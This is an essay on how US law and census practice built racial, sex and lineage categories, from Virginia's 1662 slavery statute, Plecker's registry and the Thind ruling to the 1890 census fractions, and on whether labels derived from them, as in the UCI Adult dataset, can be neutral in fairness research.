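# Demographic categories in the history of exclusion in the United States, and whether labels built on them can be neutral in data science

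## What a demographic label is and what it would mean for one to be neutral

A demographic label is the value recorded for a person under a category such as race, sex or sexual orientation. American legislatures, courts and agencies long used such categories to decide who could be free, become a citizen, marry, keep a job or enter the country. Many of the same category names now head columns in the datasets used for machine learning, in which programs learn from examples to make predictions. Most people who work with these columns treat the labels as plain facts about a person, like a date of birth. Critics argue that categories made to exclude people cannot produce an objective record of anyone.

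### One row and what lies behind it

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) is a table of 48,842 people from a government survey, used to predict from fourteen facts about each person whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. One row in *uci adult income*, a copy on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, describes a never-married 32-year-old who worked 50 hours a week in sales and earned $50,000 or less. The row lists the person's race as "Black" and sex as "Male". Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, counted more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness that used the table. They traced its rows to the 1994 Current Population Survey, the household survey from which the government estimates unemployment. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) gives the month as March.

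Each of the two entries depends on a list of permitted values, a rule for sorting people into them, and an occasion when someone applied the rule.

Adult's list for race has five values: White, Black, Asian-Pac-Islander, Amer-Indian-Eskimo and Other. Its list for sex has two. The survey could have used other lists for both. According to IPUMS CPS, an archive that makes the survey's data comparable across years, the March supplement used only "white", "negro" and "other" for race until 1987. It added the Asian and American Indian groups in 1988 and dropped "other" in 1997. From 2003 people could report more than one race, which raised the number of codes to 21 and later to 26. Adult's next row lists a 40-year-old craft worker as "Asian-Pac-Islander". Seven years earlier, the survey would have recorded the same man as "other". The survey also had a separate question about origin or descent,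 with answers such as Mexican, Puerto Rican and Cuban, but Adult has no column for it.

The rule is harder to see because the table doesn't record it. The Census Bureau's *Basic Monthly Survey*, a manual for the survey's interviewers written in or after 1994, bases race on self-identification, not on a scientific definition, and has people report the race with which they most closely identify. The rule can change while the answers stay the same. According to IPUMS CPS, the bureau began in January 1996 to move every "Other" answer into one of the four main categories, because a surge in these answers had caused severe underestimates of the American Indian and Asian or Pacific Islander populations. Someone who answered "Other" in both December and January would have received a different label each month.

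For sex, however, the Census Bureau's *Basic Monthly Survey*, in a questionnaire whose opening screen is dated May 1994, had interviewers enter the appropriate sex and ask about it "only if necessary". If two spouses were entered as the same sex, the program sent the interviewer back to make corrections, but it accepted the answer that neither entry was wrong.

A label also depends on the event in which someone chose it. One member of a household could answer for everyone, usually by picking from a printed card. Interviewers took the answers in a household's first month and checked them in its fifth, so a March row may hold an answer from an earlier month. If a person refused the race question, the manual instructed the interviewer to fill in the value "by observation" at a later visit. If the same practice applied in March 1994, the salesman's row doesn't show whether he chose the word "Black",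 a housemate chose it for him, or an interviewer judged by his appearance.

Self-identification is a person's own choice of category from the options offered. Ascription is the assignment of a category to a person by someone else, such as a clerk, a census taker, a police officer or a hired annotator. A housemate's answer on someone's behalf is also ascription, even though the survey's files count it as self-identification. The Census Bureau instructed its interviewers to ask about race even when it seemed obvious, because studies had found significant differences between the results of asking and observing. NORC, which runs the General Social Survey, for many years let interviewers code race by sight unless they were in doubt.

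Models can also ascribe demographic labels to people. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) used models to label the perceived gender and race of people in a very large collection of web images. It acknowledges that any gender inferred from a picture is an assumption based on social norms and stereotypes.

### Why machine learning needs the column

Comparing how a system treats two groups requires knowing who belongs to each. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes an institution that wanted to check its AI systems for racial bias and first had to solve what the paper calls a demographic data problem. The institution chose to estimate each member's race as a set of probabilities. The paper calls race an "admittedly socially-constructed concept" and argues that giving up on measurement would leave important biases undetectable.

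A protected attribute, often written A, is a demographic label that anti-discrimination law or a fairness test singles out. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, prefer "marginalization attribute", but the mathematics is the same. Let X stand for everything else known about a person, Y for the outcome to be predicted and Ŷ for the model's prediction. Both Y and A serve as ground truth, meaning recorded values that a model is trained or scored against as if they were correct. Three definitions of fairness recur.

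Fairness through unawareness: Ŷ = f(X), with A left out of X.

The model may use anything except the protected attribute, A. This is the color-blind approach applied to a model, and the only one of the three that anyone can satisfy without collecting A. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call it ineffective because other columns contain "redundant encodings" of the missing one. In the Adult dataset, for example, the relationship column still has the values "Husband" and "Wife" after the sex column is deleted.

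Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

Demographic parity requires that the same share of people in both groups get the favorable prediction. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could meet this condition by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approved the same share of each. They also object that the condition can rule out a perfect predictor. Ding and colleagues report that in 1994 an income of $50,000 was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, but at the 88th for Black Americans and the 89th for women. A model that correctly predicted who earned more than $50,000 would therefore give the favorable prediction to a much smaller share of women than men, and would fail the condition.

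Equality of opportunity: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1).

Equal opportunity compares only people who have the favorable outcome. Among those who would repay a loan, for example, the same share of each group must get one. Equalized odds is stricter and also requires equal shares among those who would not repay. Limiting the comparison this way matters for data like Adult, where a model that predicted a low income for every woman would be correct for about nine women in ten but would identify none of those who earned more than $50,000.

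These definitions often conflict. Carey and Wu review proofs that some sets of fairness conditions can all hold at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the model makes no mistakes. Parity and opportunity are both functions of A, but neither formula has a term for how anyone determined A.

A hypothetical example shows the effect that omission can have. Suppose a lender has 100 creditworthy applicants, 50 in each of two groups, and approves 40 from the first and 20 from the second. The approval rates are 80% and 40%, a gap of 40 points. Now suppose a clerk records ten people from the second group as members of the first, while the lender's decisions stay the same. If all ten were approved, the rates become 83% and 25%, and the gap grows to 58 points. If all ten were rejected, the rates become 67% and 50%, and the gap shrinks to 17 points.

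Researchers still routinely make choices of this sort. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (2026) uses the Adult dataset as a test case with race reduced to White and Non-White, a division that no respondent was asked about.

### Construction and reification

Benthall and Haynes (2019), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, observe that fairness research gives little attention to how A is assigned, why it deserves protection, and who decided that it does. They argue that a racial label records an event at a particular time and place, and that it is a mistake to read it as ground truth about a quality of the person. They propose that every racial label in a dataset come with a note of who assigned it, when, and under what circumstances. The Adult dataset has no such notes, and for most rows one could not be written now.

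Two ideas underlie that advice. The first, social construction, is the view that a category exists in its present form because of social rules and practices. A constructed category can still have real effects. For example, legislators could have set the age of legal adulthood at 17 or 21, but a person one day short of 18 still cannot sign a lease. The second idea, reification, is the mistake of treating a category that people made as a natural property of individuals, for example by supposing that something in the body changes on an eighteenth birthday. The survey accepted the first idea and avoided the second when it declined in its manual to tie race to biology but continued to collect data on race.

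Benthall and Haynes argue that a system that ignores race will learn the inequalities already present in its data, but that a system that uses racial labels, even to correct those inequalities, reinforces the categories. The second concern assumes that measuring a status category helps to perpetuate it. Not everyone will accept this causal claim, and it needs its own evidence.

### Three senses of "neutral"

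Much of the quarrel over labels comes from using one word for three different properties.

A label is neutral in origin if the people who created its categories did not design them to favor anyone. Judging whether a label meets this condition is usually a historical question about their purposes.

A label is neutral as measurement if different recorders would give the same person the same value. The person being labeled counts as a recorder too, so a police officer and the man he is booking may disagree. A label can meet this standard and still lack what social scientists call construct validity, which means that it measures the attribute it is named for. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, for example, checked its automatic labels for high agreement with perceived gender and race *stereotypes*. Annotators who share a stereotype will agree closely even when it is wrong about the person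 being labeled.

A label is neutral in use if it gives no group an advantage. This kind of neutrality always depends partly on how people use the data, because an employer can screen applicants by the same race column that an auditor uses to compute hiring rates.

A label can pass some of these tests and fail others. The first federal census, in 1790, counted "slaves" apart from free white people and all other free persons. Two census takers at the same door would seldom have disagreed about who was legally enslaved, so the label was probably very good as measurement. But it was not neutral in origin, because the status existed to benefit slaveholders, or in use, because the Constitution's three-fifths rule used the count to give slaveholding states extra seats in Congress. A ZIP code can fail in use alone. Postal planners drew the boundaries to route mail, and any two clerks will write the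 same five digits for a house, but a lender who sets interest rates by ZIP code can still put one group at a disadvantage.

The salesman's "Black" is a more mixed case than either. The category has a long history of exclusion, recorders sometimes disagree about who belongs in it, and its effect depends on who uses the table and for what purpose.

### The argument to be tested

Critics of the labels argue that American institutions defined categories of lineage, race, gender and sexuality to deny some people freedom, citizenship, marriage, work or entry. They say the labels in many present-day datasets derive from those categories and keep much of their structure, so such labels are not objective and data science cannot treat them as neutral facts about a person.

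"Not objective" could mean a failure in any of the three senses, and each calls for different evidence. Statutes, court rulings, census instructions and government files can show why officials drew a line where they did, which is evidence about origin. They are much weaker evidence about measurement today, which is better tested by comparing two records of the same person, made by different people or in different years, or by auditing a dataset to trace a column back to whoever filled it in. Neutrality in use needs evidence of consequences. This can come from experiments that change only the label, from formulas and scoring systems that take race or sex as an input, and from civil rights enforcement, where agencies have used the categories of exclusion to find out whether exclusion continued.

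The inference is weak because a discriminatory purpose in the past does not by itself make two recorders disagree now or make an audit unfair. To show that a label's origin keeps it from being neutral in either of the other senses, the critic has to identify a mechanism. For instance, an old boundary might still determine who is placed in which group, or people on one side of it might still be worse off for being there.

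## Statutes and court rulings on lineage and race

The laws that drew racial lines give each rule's wording and date, and usually the right that depended on it. They show much less about how clerks and judges classified actual people. Virginia has plenty of evidence of both the rules and their application, because its legislature repeatedly redefined race over more than two centuries and its registrar of births argued by letter with the people he classified.

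### Slavery through the mother

In the mid-seventeenth century, English colonists in Virginia were fathering children with enslaved African women, and the colony had no statute on whether those children were free. English common law presumed that a child took the father's status, but in December 1662 the colonial assembly reversed the presumption. The act, as printed in Encyclopedia Virginia's *Negro womens children to serve according to the condition of the mother* (2020), held every child born in the colony "bond or free only according to the condition of the mother". It also doubled the fine for any Christian who had sex outside marriage with a Black man or woman.

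The Virginia act made slavery legally heritable through the mother. A planter who fathered a child with a woman he enslaved owned the child and, if the child was a girl, her children. Morgan (2018), in *Partus sequitur ventrem* (Latin for "offspring follows belly"), connects the act to Elizabeth Key, who had sought her freedom in the 1650s as the daughter of an Englishman. Morgan argues that the legislators borrowed from the law of livestock, under which the owner of a ewe also owns the lamb. She also argues that when Virginia wrote the rule into law, slaveowners around the English Atlantic already assumed that children inherited slavery from their mothers. Planters in Barbados acted on this assumption, although the colony's comprehensive slave code of 1661 did not define who could be a slave.

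The clause that sets a child's status doesn't mention race, which appears only in the preamble and the clause on fines. A free Black woman's children were free. So were a white woman's children by a Black father, but from 1691 they had to work as indentured servants until they were thirty (Endo 2022, *Redefining Race*). Because freedom passed through women, a court case could depend on how a single female ancestor was labeled. According to Virginia Places' *The "One-Drop" Rule and Racial Identification By Whites, Blacks, and Native Americans*, a county court declared Rachel Findley free in 1773 because she descended from an Indian woman. Her enslaver then moved her to another county and sold her, and she regained her freedom only after a second ruling 47 years later.

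The 1662 act gave a child the mother's status, whether it was higher or lower than the father's. This differed somewhat from hypodescent, the rule that a child of parents from two groups belongs to the group with lower status. The two rules produced the same result when the father was free and the mother was enslaved, the case that mattered to planters. The assembly needed another rule for free people of mixed ancestry.

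### A line that moved

In 1705, Virginia barred "any negro, mulatto or Indian" from public office. *An act declaring who shall not bear office in this country*, reproduced in Encyclopedia Virginia, set a fine of £500 and another £20 for each month that an offender stayed in the post. To settle doubts about who was a "mulatto", the act included the child of an Indian and the child, grandchild or great-grandchild of a Black person. The definition and the exclusion are in the same statute, so there is little doubt that the definition was meant to help determine who was excluded.

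Later Virginia legislatures repeatedly changed the legal definitions of race. *An act declaring what persons shall be deemed mulattoes* (Encyclopedia Virginia, 2020), passed in 1785 and effective in 1787, narrowed the category of mulatto to people with a Black grandparent or "one-fourth part or more of negro blood". In 1833, *An ACT concerning descendants of indians and other persons of mixed blood* (Encyclopedia Virginia) created a procedure for declaring someone neither white, Black nor mulatto. After emancipation the legal term became "colored person". The Code of 1887 kept the threshold at one-fourth, and *An Act to amend and re-enact section 49 of the Code* (Encyclopedia Virginia, 2020) lowered it to one-sixteenth in 1910.

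The Virginia General Assembly's *An ACT to preserve racial integrity* (1924), usually known as the Racial Integrity Act, defined a "white person" as someone with "no trace whatsoever of any blood other than Caucasian", with one exception for Indian ancestry. It did not change the definition of "colored person", which still required at least one-sixteenth Black ancestry in the 1924 code (Encyclopedia Virginia, *Colored Persons and Indians Defined*). The Virginia General Assembly's *An ACT to amend and re-enact section 67 of the Code* (1930) extended that definition to anyone with "ascertainable" Black ancestry.

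The fractions follow a simple formula. If f is the share of a person's ancestry that the law counts as Black, then:

f(child) = ½ × [f(mother) + f(father)]

A person with one Black great-grandparent and seven white ones has one-eighth Black ancestry. If the one Black ancestor is two generations further back, the share is one thirty-second. The statutes would have labeled these two people as follows.

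| Law in force | Test | One-eighth | One thirty-second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1705 | Black parent, grandparent or great-grandparent | Mulatto | Not mulatto |
| 1787 | One-fourth or more | Not mulatto | Not mulatto |
| 1887 | One-fourth or more | Not colored | Not colored |
| 1910 | One-sixteenth or more | Colored | Not colored |
| 1924 | "White" requires no trace; "colored" still requires one-sixteenth | Colored | Neither white nor colored |
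| 1930 | Any ascertainable Black ancestry | Colored | Colored, if someone could establish it |

A woman born in 1880 with one Black great-grandparent would not have been classified as colored when she was growing up. In 1910, at about thirty, she would have been reclassified as colored and lost the right to marry a white man, though her ancestry had not changed. Between 1924 and 1930, the person in the last column had too much Black ancestry to be classified as white but not enough to be classified as colored.

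Courts applied the fractions literally. In *McPherson v. Commonwealth* (1877), the judges considered whether Rowena McPherson's marriage to a white man was illegal. Her half-uncle testified that her great-grandmother, a brown-skinned woman, had told him she was half Indian. The judges concluded that less than one-fourth of McPherson's ancestry was Black, which made her marriage legal. They added that if it was even "but one drop less" than one-fourth, she was not Black in law.

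The arithmetic in the case also depended on a starting value for the earliest ancestor, which no one could measure. Someone had to have labeled that ancestor already, by sight, reputation or family memory. Halving the value in each generation made the result look precise, but every fraction was only as reliable as that first label.

Under the "no trace" test, which uses no fractions, a child is non-white if either parent is, so the label passes to every later generation, however many white ancestors follow. This is the strictest form of hypodescent, known as the one-drop rule. The Census Bureau gave its enumerators a version of it for the 1930 census. The rule makes ancestry harder to check, since one overlooked ancestor in any generation changes the classification.

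### The exception for Pocahontas

The "no trace" test, applied consistently, would have denied white status to some of the most prominent families in Virginia, who claimed descent from Pocahontas, the daughter of a Powhatan chief, and the English planter John Rolfe, who married in 1614. The 1924 act therefore counted as white anyone with one-sixteenth or less American Indian ancestry and no other non-white ancestry. Encyclopedia Virginia's *Instructions on Preserving Racial Integrity* lists descendants of Thomas Jefferson among those who benefited from this exception.

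The one-sixteenth allowance was generous. About ten generations separated Pocahontas from adults of 1924, so a single line of descent would give a share of around one in a thousand, while one great-great-grandparent gives a share of one-sixteenth. A Virginian with one Indian great-great-grandparent could therefore count as white under the law, while a neighbor with one Black great-great-grandparent counted as colored. The families' social position can explain this difference, but biology can't, since the fractions are identical.

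Dorr (1999), in *Arm in Arm*, found that the original bill for Virginia's Racial Integrity Act of 1924 required everyone born before 1912 to register by race. Legislators removed the requirement because it would have cost too much and might have classed "good" families as "mongrel". Registration became voluntary, at a fee of 25 cents. Dorr also observes that the act defined only whites and did nothing to stop Black, Indian and Asian Virginians from marrying one another. She argues that its sponsors, who believed in eugenics (the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children), were also trying to control the behavior of white women. Walter Plecker, the official in charge of enforcing the act, presented it in *Virginia's Attempt to Adjust the Color Problem* (1925) as an effort to postpone the day "when this is no longer a white man's country".

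### The registrar and his records

Plecker, a physician, ran Virginia's Bureau of Vital Statistics from 1912 to 1946, so birth, marriage and death certificates passed through his office. In *The New Virginia Law to Preserve Racial Integrity* (1924), he estimated that 10,000 to 20,000 "near white" people in the state had some Black ancestry. He also used the bulletin to tell physicians and others who reported births to stop accepting "Indian" for anyone with a Black ancestor. He soon decided that no native-born Virginia Indian was free of Black ancestry. The statute contained no such finding and listed American Indian as one of the entries a person could register.

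Plecker's office enforced this belief through individual birth certificates. Endo reports that in 1924 Plecker threatened a midwife in Rockbridge County with prosecution if she gave the wrong color for a newborn. In 1940 he returned a birth certificate to Henry King, who had given his race as "Black Hark Indian", and offered to accept a new one that read "colored or negro". In 1942 he kept William Bradby's certificate because it listed his parents as "Half Breed Indian".

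Plecker's office attached notes to older records, contradicting the original entries. Birchett, who examined examples at the Library of Virginia, describes a 1913 certificate with a letter on the back arguing that the mother, Cora Stewart, was not Indian because an 1893 birth register listed her as "colored". The 1893 register had offered only "white" and "colored", so it could not have recorded her as Indian. Birchett also found a couple who had married under a white license in 1900 and whose record an official later changed to "colored".

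In January 1943 Plecker sent local officials *Surnames, by Counties and Cities*, a list of suspect families. It names Bradby, Langston and Custalow in King William County, for example, and Branham, Johns and Sorrells in Amherst County. Plecker wrote that the Beverly family was trying to "evade the situation" by using the name Burch. He treated a surname in a given county as grounds for suspecting everyone who had it. Statisticians today also estimate race from surnames and addresses, but they produce probabilities, usually to look for discrimination.

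Not all of this was authorized by law. In September 1942 William Kinckle Allen, a lawyer for Indians in Amherst County, requested copies of birth certificates, and Plecker insisted on adding a note that rejected the stated race. Another lawyer, John Randolph Tucker, replied that no statute let the registrar act as "judge and jury", and threatened to take him to court. Plecker admitted privately that he had been "doing a good deal of bluffing" and had always known it would not stand up legally. In 1944 the assembly made adding such notes the registrar's duty. As in 1662, a statute formalized what officials or owners were already doing. Endo bases this account on Plecker's correspondence, which is better evidence of practice than the text of either act.

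The label was uncertain even when people argued over it in detail in court. Soon after the act took effect, the clerk in Rockbridge County refused Atha Sorrells a license to marry a white man. According to the Library of Virginia, the court heard about her family tree, land warrants, an ancestor's service in the War of 1812, and an 1876 ruling that another ancestor was white. The statute was supposed to classify people by ancestry, but much of the evidence was about reputation. Witnesses described which churches and schools the families attended, whom they married, and what the neighbors thought of their color. The judge decided that her non-white ancestors were Indian and few enough for her to count as white. Encyclopedia Virginia's *Walter A. Plecker* describes another case, in which a court ruled that Samuel Branham was a "Negro" and ordered him never to live with his wife again.

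Different offices could also give the same person different labels. Mantly Langston registered for the draft as Indian in 1917. Birchett found that in 1942 Langston had to choose from a list and registered as white. State and local officials decided to put Virginia Indians with at least one-quarter Indian ancestry and no known Black ancestry in white units and the rest in "colored" ones. Virginia Places reports that some Chickahominy men entered the army as "colored" and then won reclassification as "white", while some Rappahannock men refused to report at all. Federal judges eventually ruled that inductees could designate their own race.

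The recorded number of Virginia Indians fell 75%, from 779 in the 1930 census to 198 in 1940, according to *Racial Integrity Act of 1924* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Deaths and migration are unlikely to explain most of the drop, and Plecker's campaign is an obvious possible cause of the rest. But federal enumerators took the census, not the state registrar, so the two totals alone can't show how much of the decline he caused. His effect on individual families is easier to establish, because the altered certificates survive. The historians Ashley Craig and Gregory Smithers write in *Time* that Virginia reclassified hundreds of Indians under Plecker and changed records going back to the 1850s.

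### Who could become a citizen

Federal law used racial labels to decide who could naturalize. The Naturalization Act of 1790 let only a "free white person" apply. Congress extended eligibility to people of African nativity or descent in 1870 and to Chinese, Filipino and Indian immigrants, among others, in the 1940s. It removed the racial requirement in 1952. Until Congress made them eligible, immigrants from much of Asia who wanted to naturalize had to persuade a judge that they were white.

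Takao Ozawa was born in Japan and had lived in the United States and Hawaii for about twenty years. He had attended the University of California, spoke English at home and sent his children to American schools. In *Ozawa v. United States* (1922), the Supreme Court accepted that he was well qualified for citizenship by character and education. It rejected skin color as a test because complexion varies too much within every group to draw a workable line. The Court held that "white person" meant a person of "what is popularly known as the Caucasian race", and that Ozawa was clearly not Caucasian.

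Bhagat Singh Thind, a Sikh from Punjab who had served in the US Army during the First World War, seemed to meet that standard, since many ethnologists of the day classed people from northern India as Caucasian. A federal court in Oregon granted him citizenship in 1920, and the government appealed. In *United States v. Bhagat Singh Thind* (1923), Justice George Sutherland, who had written the Ozawa opinion three months earlier, conceded for the Court that some scientific authorities supported Thind. But the Court ruled against him, holding that "white" was a word of common speech, to be read according to "the understanding of the common man".

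If "white" meant Caucasian as ethnologists used the word, Ozawa would fail and Thind would probably pass. If it meant what ordinary white Americans took it to mean, both would fail. Critics have long concluded that the Court relied on science when it supported exclusion and dropped it when it didn't. The decisions are formally consistent, because the Ozawa opinion also uses the word "popularly" and the justices presented the second ruling as an explanation of the first. But this consistency doesn't make the test more objective, because the justices took no evidence on what the common man thought and supplied the answer themselves.

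The Thind test made ascription the legal definition of race. A person was white if observers would say so, whatever his ancestry. Recorders could agree on such a label even if it measured only a stereotype. After the 1923 ruling, the government canceled the citizenship of dozens of Indian immigrants. The ruling also exposed them to laws in several western states that barred "aliens ineligible to citizenship" from owning farmland. Thind became a citizen in 1936, after Congress made an exception for veterans of the war.

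### Fractions of Indian ancestry

Blood quantum is the fraction of a person's ancestry counted as Native, used to decide legal status or membership. Virginia used the same arithmetic for Black ancestry but set a lower threshold. Under its 1910 statute, a person with at least one-sixteenth Black ancestry was colored, while a person with at least one-fourth Indian ancestry was Indian only if they were not already colored. Someone with fifteen Indian great-great-grandparents and one Black one was therefore colored.

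Under a one-drop rule, every child of a labeled parent gets the label. Under a one-fourth rule, if a person with exactly one-fourth Indian ancestry has children with a non-Indian, the children have one-eighth and fall outside the group. Heritable slavery had given owners more people to own, so a label that spread was profitable. A shrinking Indian group left fewer people with a claim to Indian land or to obligations under treaties.

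The most influential fractions came from the Dawes Rolls. In the 1890s Congress set up a commission, headed by the former senator Henry Dawes, to break up the shared land of the Cherokee, Choctaw, Chickasaw, Creek and Seminole nations into individual plots. To list the members of each nation, the commission placed some people on rolls "by blood", usually with a fraction next to the name. It entered formerly enslaved people and their descendants on separate Freedmen rolls, which had no fraction, even though some of them had Indian ancestors. In 1908 Congress used these entries to lift restrictions on selling land for Freedmen, intermarried whites and people listed at less than one-half Indian. It kept the restrictions on all the land of people listed at three-fourths or more. The restrictions had protected owners from losing their land to sale or taxation, so a clerk's estimate of ancestry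 could determine whether a family kept its land.

The Indian Reorganization Act of 1934 encouraged tribes to adopt constitutions and recover land. It defined Indians as people of Indian descent who belonged to a recognized tribe under federal jurisdiction, those members' descendants who were living on a reservation on June 1, 1934, and anyone else of "one-half or more Indian blood". Many tribes later wrote minimum blood fractions, often one-fourth, into their own membership rules.

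Whether these rules are racial is disputed. In *Morton v. Mancari* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a hiring preference at the Bureau of Indian Affairs that required both tribal membership and one-fourth Indian ancestry. The Court called the preference "political rather than racial" because it applied to members of quasi-sovereign nations. Four years later, in *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez*, the Court declined to let a federal court review a tribe's membership rule that admitted the children of men who married outsiders but not the children of women who did. On the view that tribal membership is political, a blood quantum records who belongs to a nation, as a passport does. But a nation that bases its rules on the federal rolls also adopts the commission's classifications.

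Descendants of the Creek Freedmen have challenged a citizenship rule based on the Dawes rolls. In an 1866 treaty, the Muscogee (Creek) Nation agreed to give the people its citizens had enslaved, and their descendants, the rights of native citizens. Its 1979 constitution restricted citizenship to people who were Creek "by blood", which in practice meant having an ancestor on the Dawes roll of that name. The rule set no minimum fraction of Creek ancestry, but it excluded descendants of people on the Freedmen roll, including any whose Creek ancestors the Dawes Commission had not recorded. The nation's citizenship board rejected applications from two Freedmen descendants, Rhonda Grayson and Jeffrey Kennedy. A Creek district judge ruled in their favor in 2023, and the nation's Supreme Court upheld the result in July 2025, holding that the treaty still bound the nation. The Cherokee Nation's Supreme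 Court had removed "by blood" from that nation's constitution in 2021. Neither Supreme Court had to decide whether the commission had recorded anyone's ancestry correctly.

### Ancestry without the word "race"

A law could also sort people by lineage without naming any race. The Fifteenth Amendment, ratified in 1870, forbade states to deny the vote because of race. In 1910 Oklahoma adopted a literacy test for voters, but exempted anyone who had been eligible to vote on or before January 1, 1866, or had then lived in a foreign country, and their lineal descendants. Almost no Black Americans could vote in 1866, so this grandfather clause usually exempted illiterate white men but not illiterate Black men.

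In *Guinn v. United States* (1915), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down Oklahoma's grandfather clause. The justices could find no reason for choosing a date before the Fifteenth Amendment except to bring back the conditions that the amendment had ended. They inferred this purpose from the rule itself. Oklahoma responded in 1916 with a law that automatically registered people who had voted in 1914, under the old clause, and gave most others twelve days to register or lose the vote permanently. The Court struck down that law in *Lane v. Wilson* (1939). Both laws used past access to the vote as a proxy for race, much as "Husband" and "Wife" are proxies for sex in the Adult table.

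### Loving and the end of the marriage bans

Virginia's 1924 definitions reached the Supreme Court in the case of Richard Loving, who was white, and Mildred Jeter, who had Black and Native American ancestry. They married in Washington, DC, in 1958 and returned home to Virginia, where police arrested them. According to the National Park Service's *The Racial Integrity Act, 1924*, the trial court let them choose between a year in jail and staying out of the state as a couple for 25 years. Virginia's highest court upheld the statutes, reasoning that they punished the white and non-white spouses equally.

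In *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that defense and ended the bans on interracial marriage in Virginia and fifteen other states. The justices held that equal punishment did not make a racial classification lawful, and that this one served no legitimate purpose apart from discrimination. They noted that the law banned only interracial marriages involving white people, a feature Dorr would later emphasize, and concluded that the classifications were "measures designed to maintain White Supremacy". They added that the statutes would be unconstitutional even if the state had meant to protect the integrity of every race.

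The Court held that racial classifications must survive the strictest review, so their legality depends heavily on their purpose. It did not ban all government recording or use of race, and its decision did not correct any birth certificates. When Virginia's tribes later sought federal recognition, they had to prove continuous descent using records that Plecker's office had marked "colored". The Pamunkey spent 25 years on the process. Endo reports that six other tribes obtained recognition through an act of Congress instead.

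## Census forms and population counts

Virginia's fractions applied only within the state, but the federal census sorted the whole country by race every ten years. The government's written instructions to its census takers, or enumerators, survive, so historians can trace a category from the order that created it to the totals that Congress, insurers and the army later used. Census officials sometimes called the results worthless.

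### Five columns in 1790

For the first census, the Constitution required only a count that separated free people from slaves and left out "Indians not taxed". Congress's *Act providing for the enumeration of the Inhabitants of the United States*, approved on March 1, 1790, went further, with a form that had five columns: free white males of sixteen and over, free white males under sixteen, free white females, all other free persons, and slaves. Hochschild and Powell (2008), in *Racial Reorganization and the United States Census 1850-1930*, point out that counting white people separately built race into the census from the start, although dividing up seats in Congress did not require it.

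The 1790 census recorded more detail about people of higher rank. It counted white men in two columns, which showed how many were old enough to fight, and white women in one, with no ages. Free Black people shared a column that recorded neither age nor sex, even though the census act required marshals to distinguish the sexes of all free persons. Pew Research Center's *Counting Race* (2025) reports that 80.7% of the people counted were free and white. The Naturalization Act, which was open only to white applicants, became law twenty-five days after the census act.

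### Fractions at the door

The 1840 census seemed to show that free Black people were far more likely to be insane than enslaved Black people, and John C. Calhoun, then secretary of state, cited it as evidence that freedom harmed them. Edward Jarvis, a Massachusetts physician, traced much of the difference to entries in the wrong column. In Worcester, for example, the returns listed 133 insane people among 151 Black residents, but those 133 were white patients at the state asylum.

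The 1850 census added a category for people of mixed ancestry. Under the U.S. Census Bureau's *1850 Census Instructions to Marshals and Assistant Marshals of the United States*, marshals wrote B for a black person and M for a "mulatto", and left the space blank for a white person. The instructions did not define "mulatto". On the separate form for enslaved people, marshals wrote the owner's name and gave each enslaved person a number instead of a name.

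Josiah Nott, a physician in Alabama, was the country's best-known advocate of polygenism, the theory that the races had separate origins. He believed that people of mixed race had few children and died young, and he wanted census data to prove it. According to Hochschild and Powell, Nott probably influenced Senator Joseph Underwood of Kentucky, who proposed recording each person's "degree of removal from pure white and black races". Senator William Seward of New York, who opposed slavery, also wanted more detail, to learn how Black Americans were progressing. Other southern senators removed the questions that treated enslaved people as individuals with names, birthplaces and children, but the color question survived with little discussion.

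Nott's theory had influenced the census instructions by 1870. The U.S. Census Bureau's *1870 Census Instructions to Assistant Marshals* extended "mulatto" to anyone with "any perceptible trace of African blood" and warned that "important scientific results" depended on classifying people correctly. A trace counted only if the marshal could perceive it, so the label depended on what he saw and what he already knew about the family.

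In 1890 Congress asked for finer divisions. The U.S. Census Bureau's *1890 Census Instructions to Enumerators* defined a "black" person as having at least three-fourths "black blood", a "mulatto" three-eighths to five-eighths, a "quadroon" one-fourth, and an "octoroon" one-eighth "or any trace". These definitions cover ancestry counted in eighths but leave gaps for finer fractions. Someone with five Black great-great-grandparents out of sixteen falls between quadroon and mulatto, and someone with eleven between mulatto and black. Enumerators received no instructions on how to work out anyone's fraction.

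The census reported 6,337,980 "negroes", 956,989 mulattoes, 105,135 quadroons and 69,936 octoroons. Its own population volume called these figures "of little value" and misleading about how far the races had mixed. The statistician Richmond Mayo-Smith had explained that the attempt would fail because people whose families had been enslaved could not know what fraction of their ancestry was Black, and enumerators could not tell from their complexion.

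The census dropped every category of Black-white mixture in 1900 and brought back "mulatto" in 1910. The results showed that the category was an unreliable measure because it depended heavily on the person recording it. The number of people recorded as mulatto fell from about 2.05 million in 1910 to 1.66 million in 1920, while the Black population as a whole grew. Births and deaths can't plausibly explain a drop of almost a fifth in ten years. The bureau's explanation was that it had employed many Black enumerators in 1910, who probably recorded more people as mulatto than white enumerators did.

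### Nationality as race

"Chinese" first appeared as a color on the main census form in 1870. A congressional report said the change would throw light on the "grave questions" raised by Chinese immigration. The census that year counted Japanese people as Chinese but excluded Hawaiians. "Japanese" became a separate entry in 1890. Hochschild and Powell connect the distinction to the politics of the time, when some opponents of Chinese immigration praised the Japanese as easier to assimilate.

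In 1890 the House also passed a bill that would have used the census to register Chinese residents. Enumerators would have given each resident a certificate, and the government could have deported any who were found without it. Senator James Eustis of Louisiana, who admitted his prejudice against the Chinese, objected that they would "wear a tag like animals" and that a census was the wrong place for such a policy. The bill failed in the Senate. In 1892 Congress required Chinese laborers to get certificates from tax collectors instead.

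The bureau's treatment of immigrants from India anticipated the Supreme Court's ruling against Bhagat Singh Thind. In reporting on the 1910 census, the bureau conceded that "pure-blood Hindus" belonged to the Caucasian race as ethnologists defined it. It still classed them as nonwhite Asiatics, because Americans commonly understood "white" to mean European and because it considered Indian civilization "distinctly different". "Hindu" became a racial label even though most of these immigrants were Sikhs.

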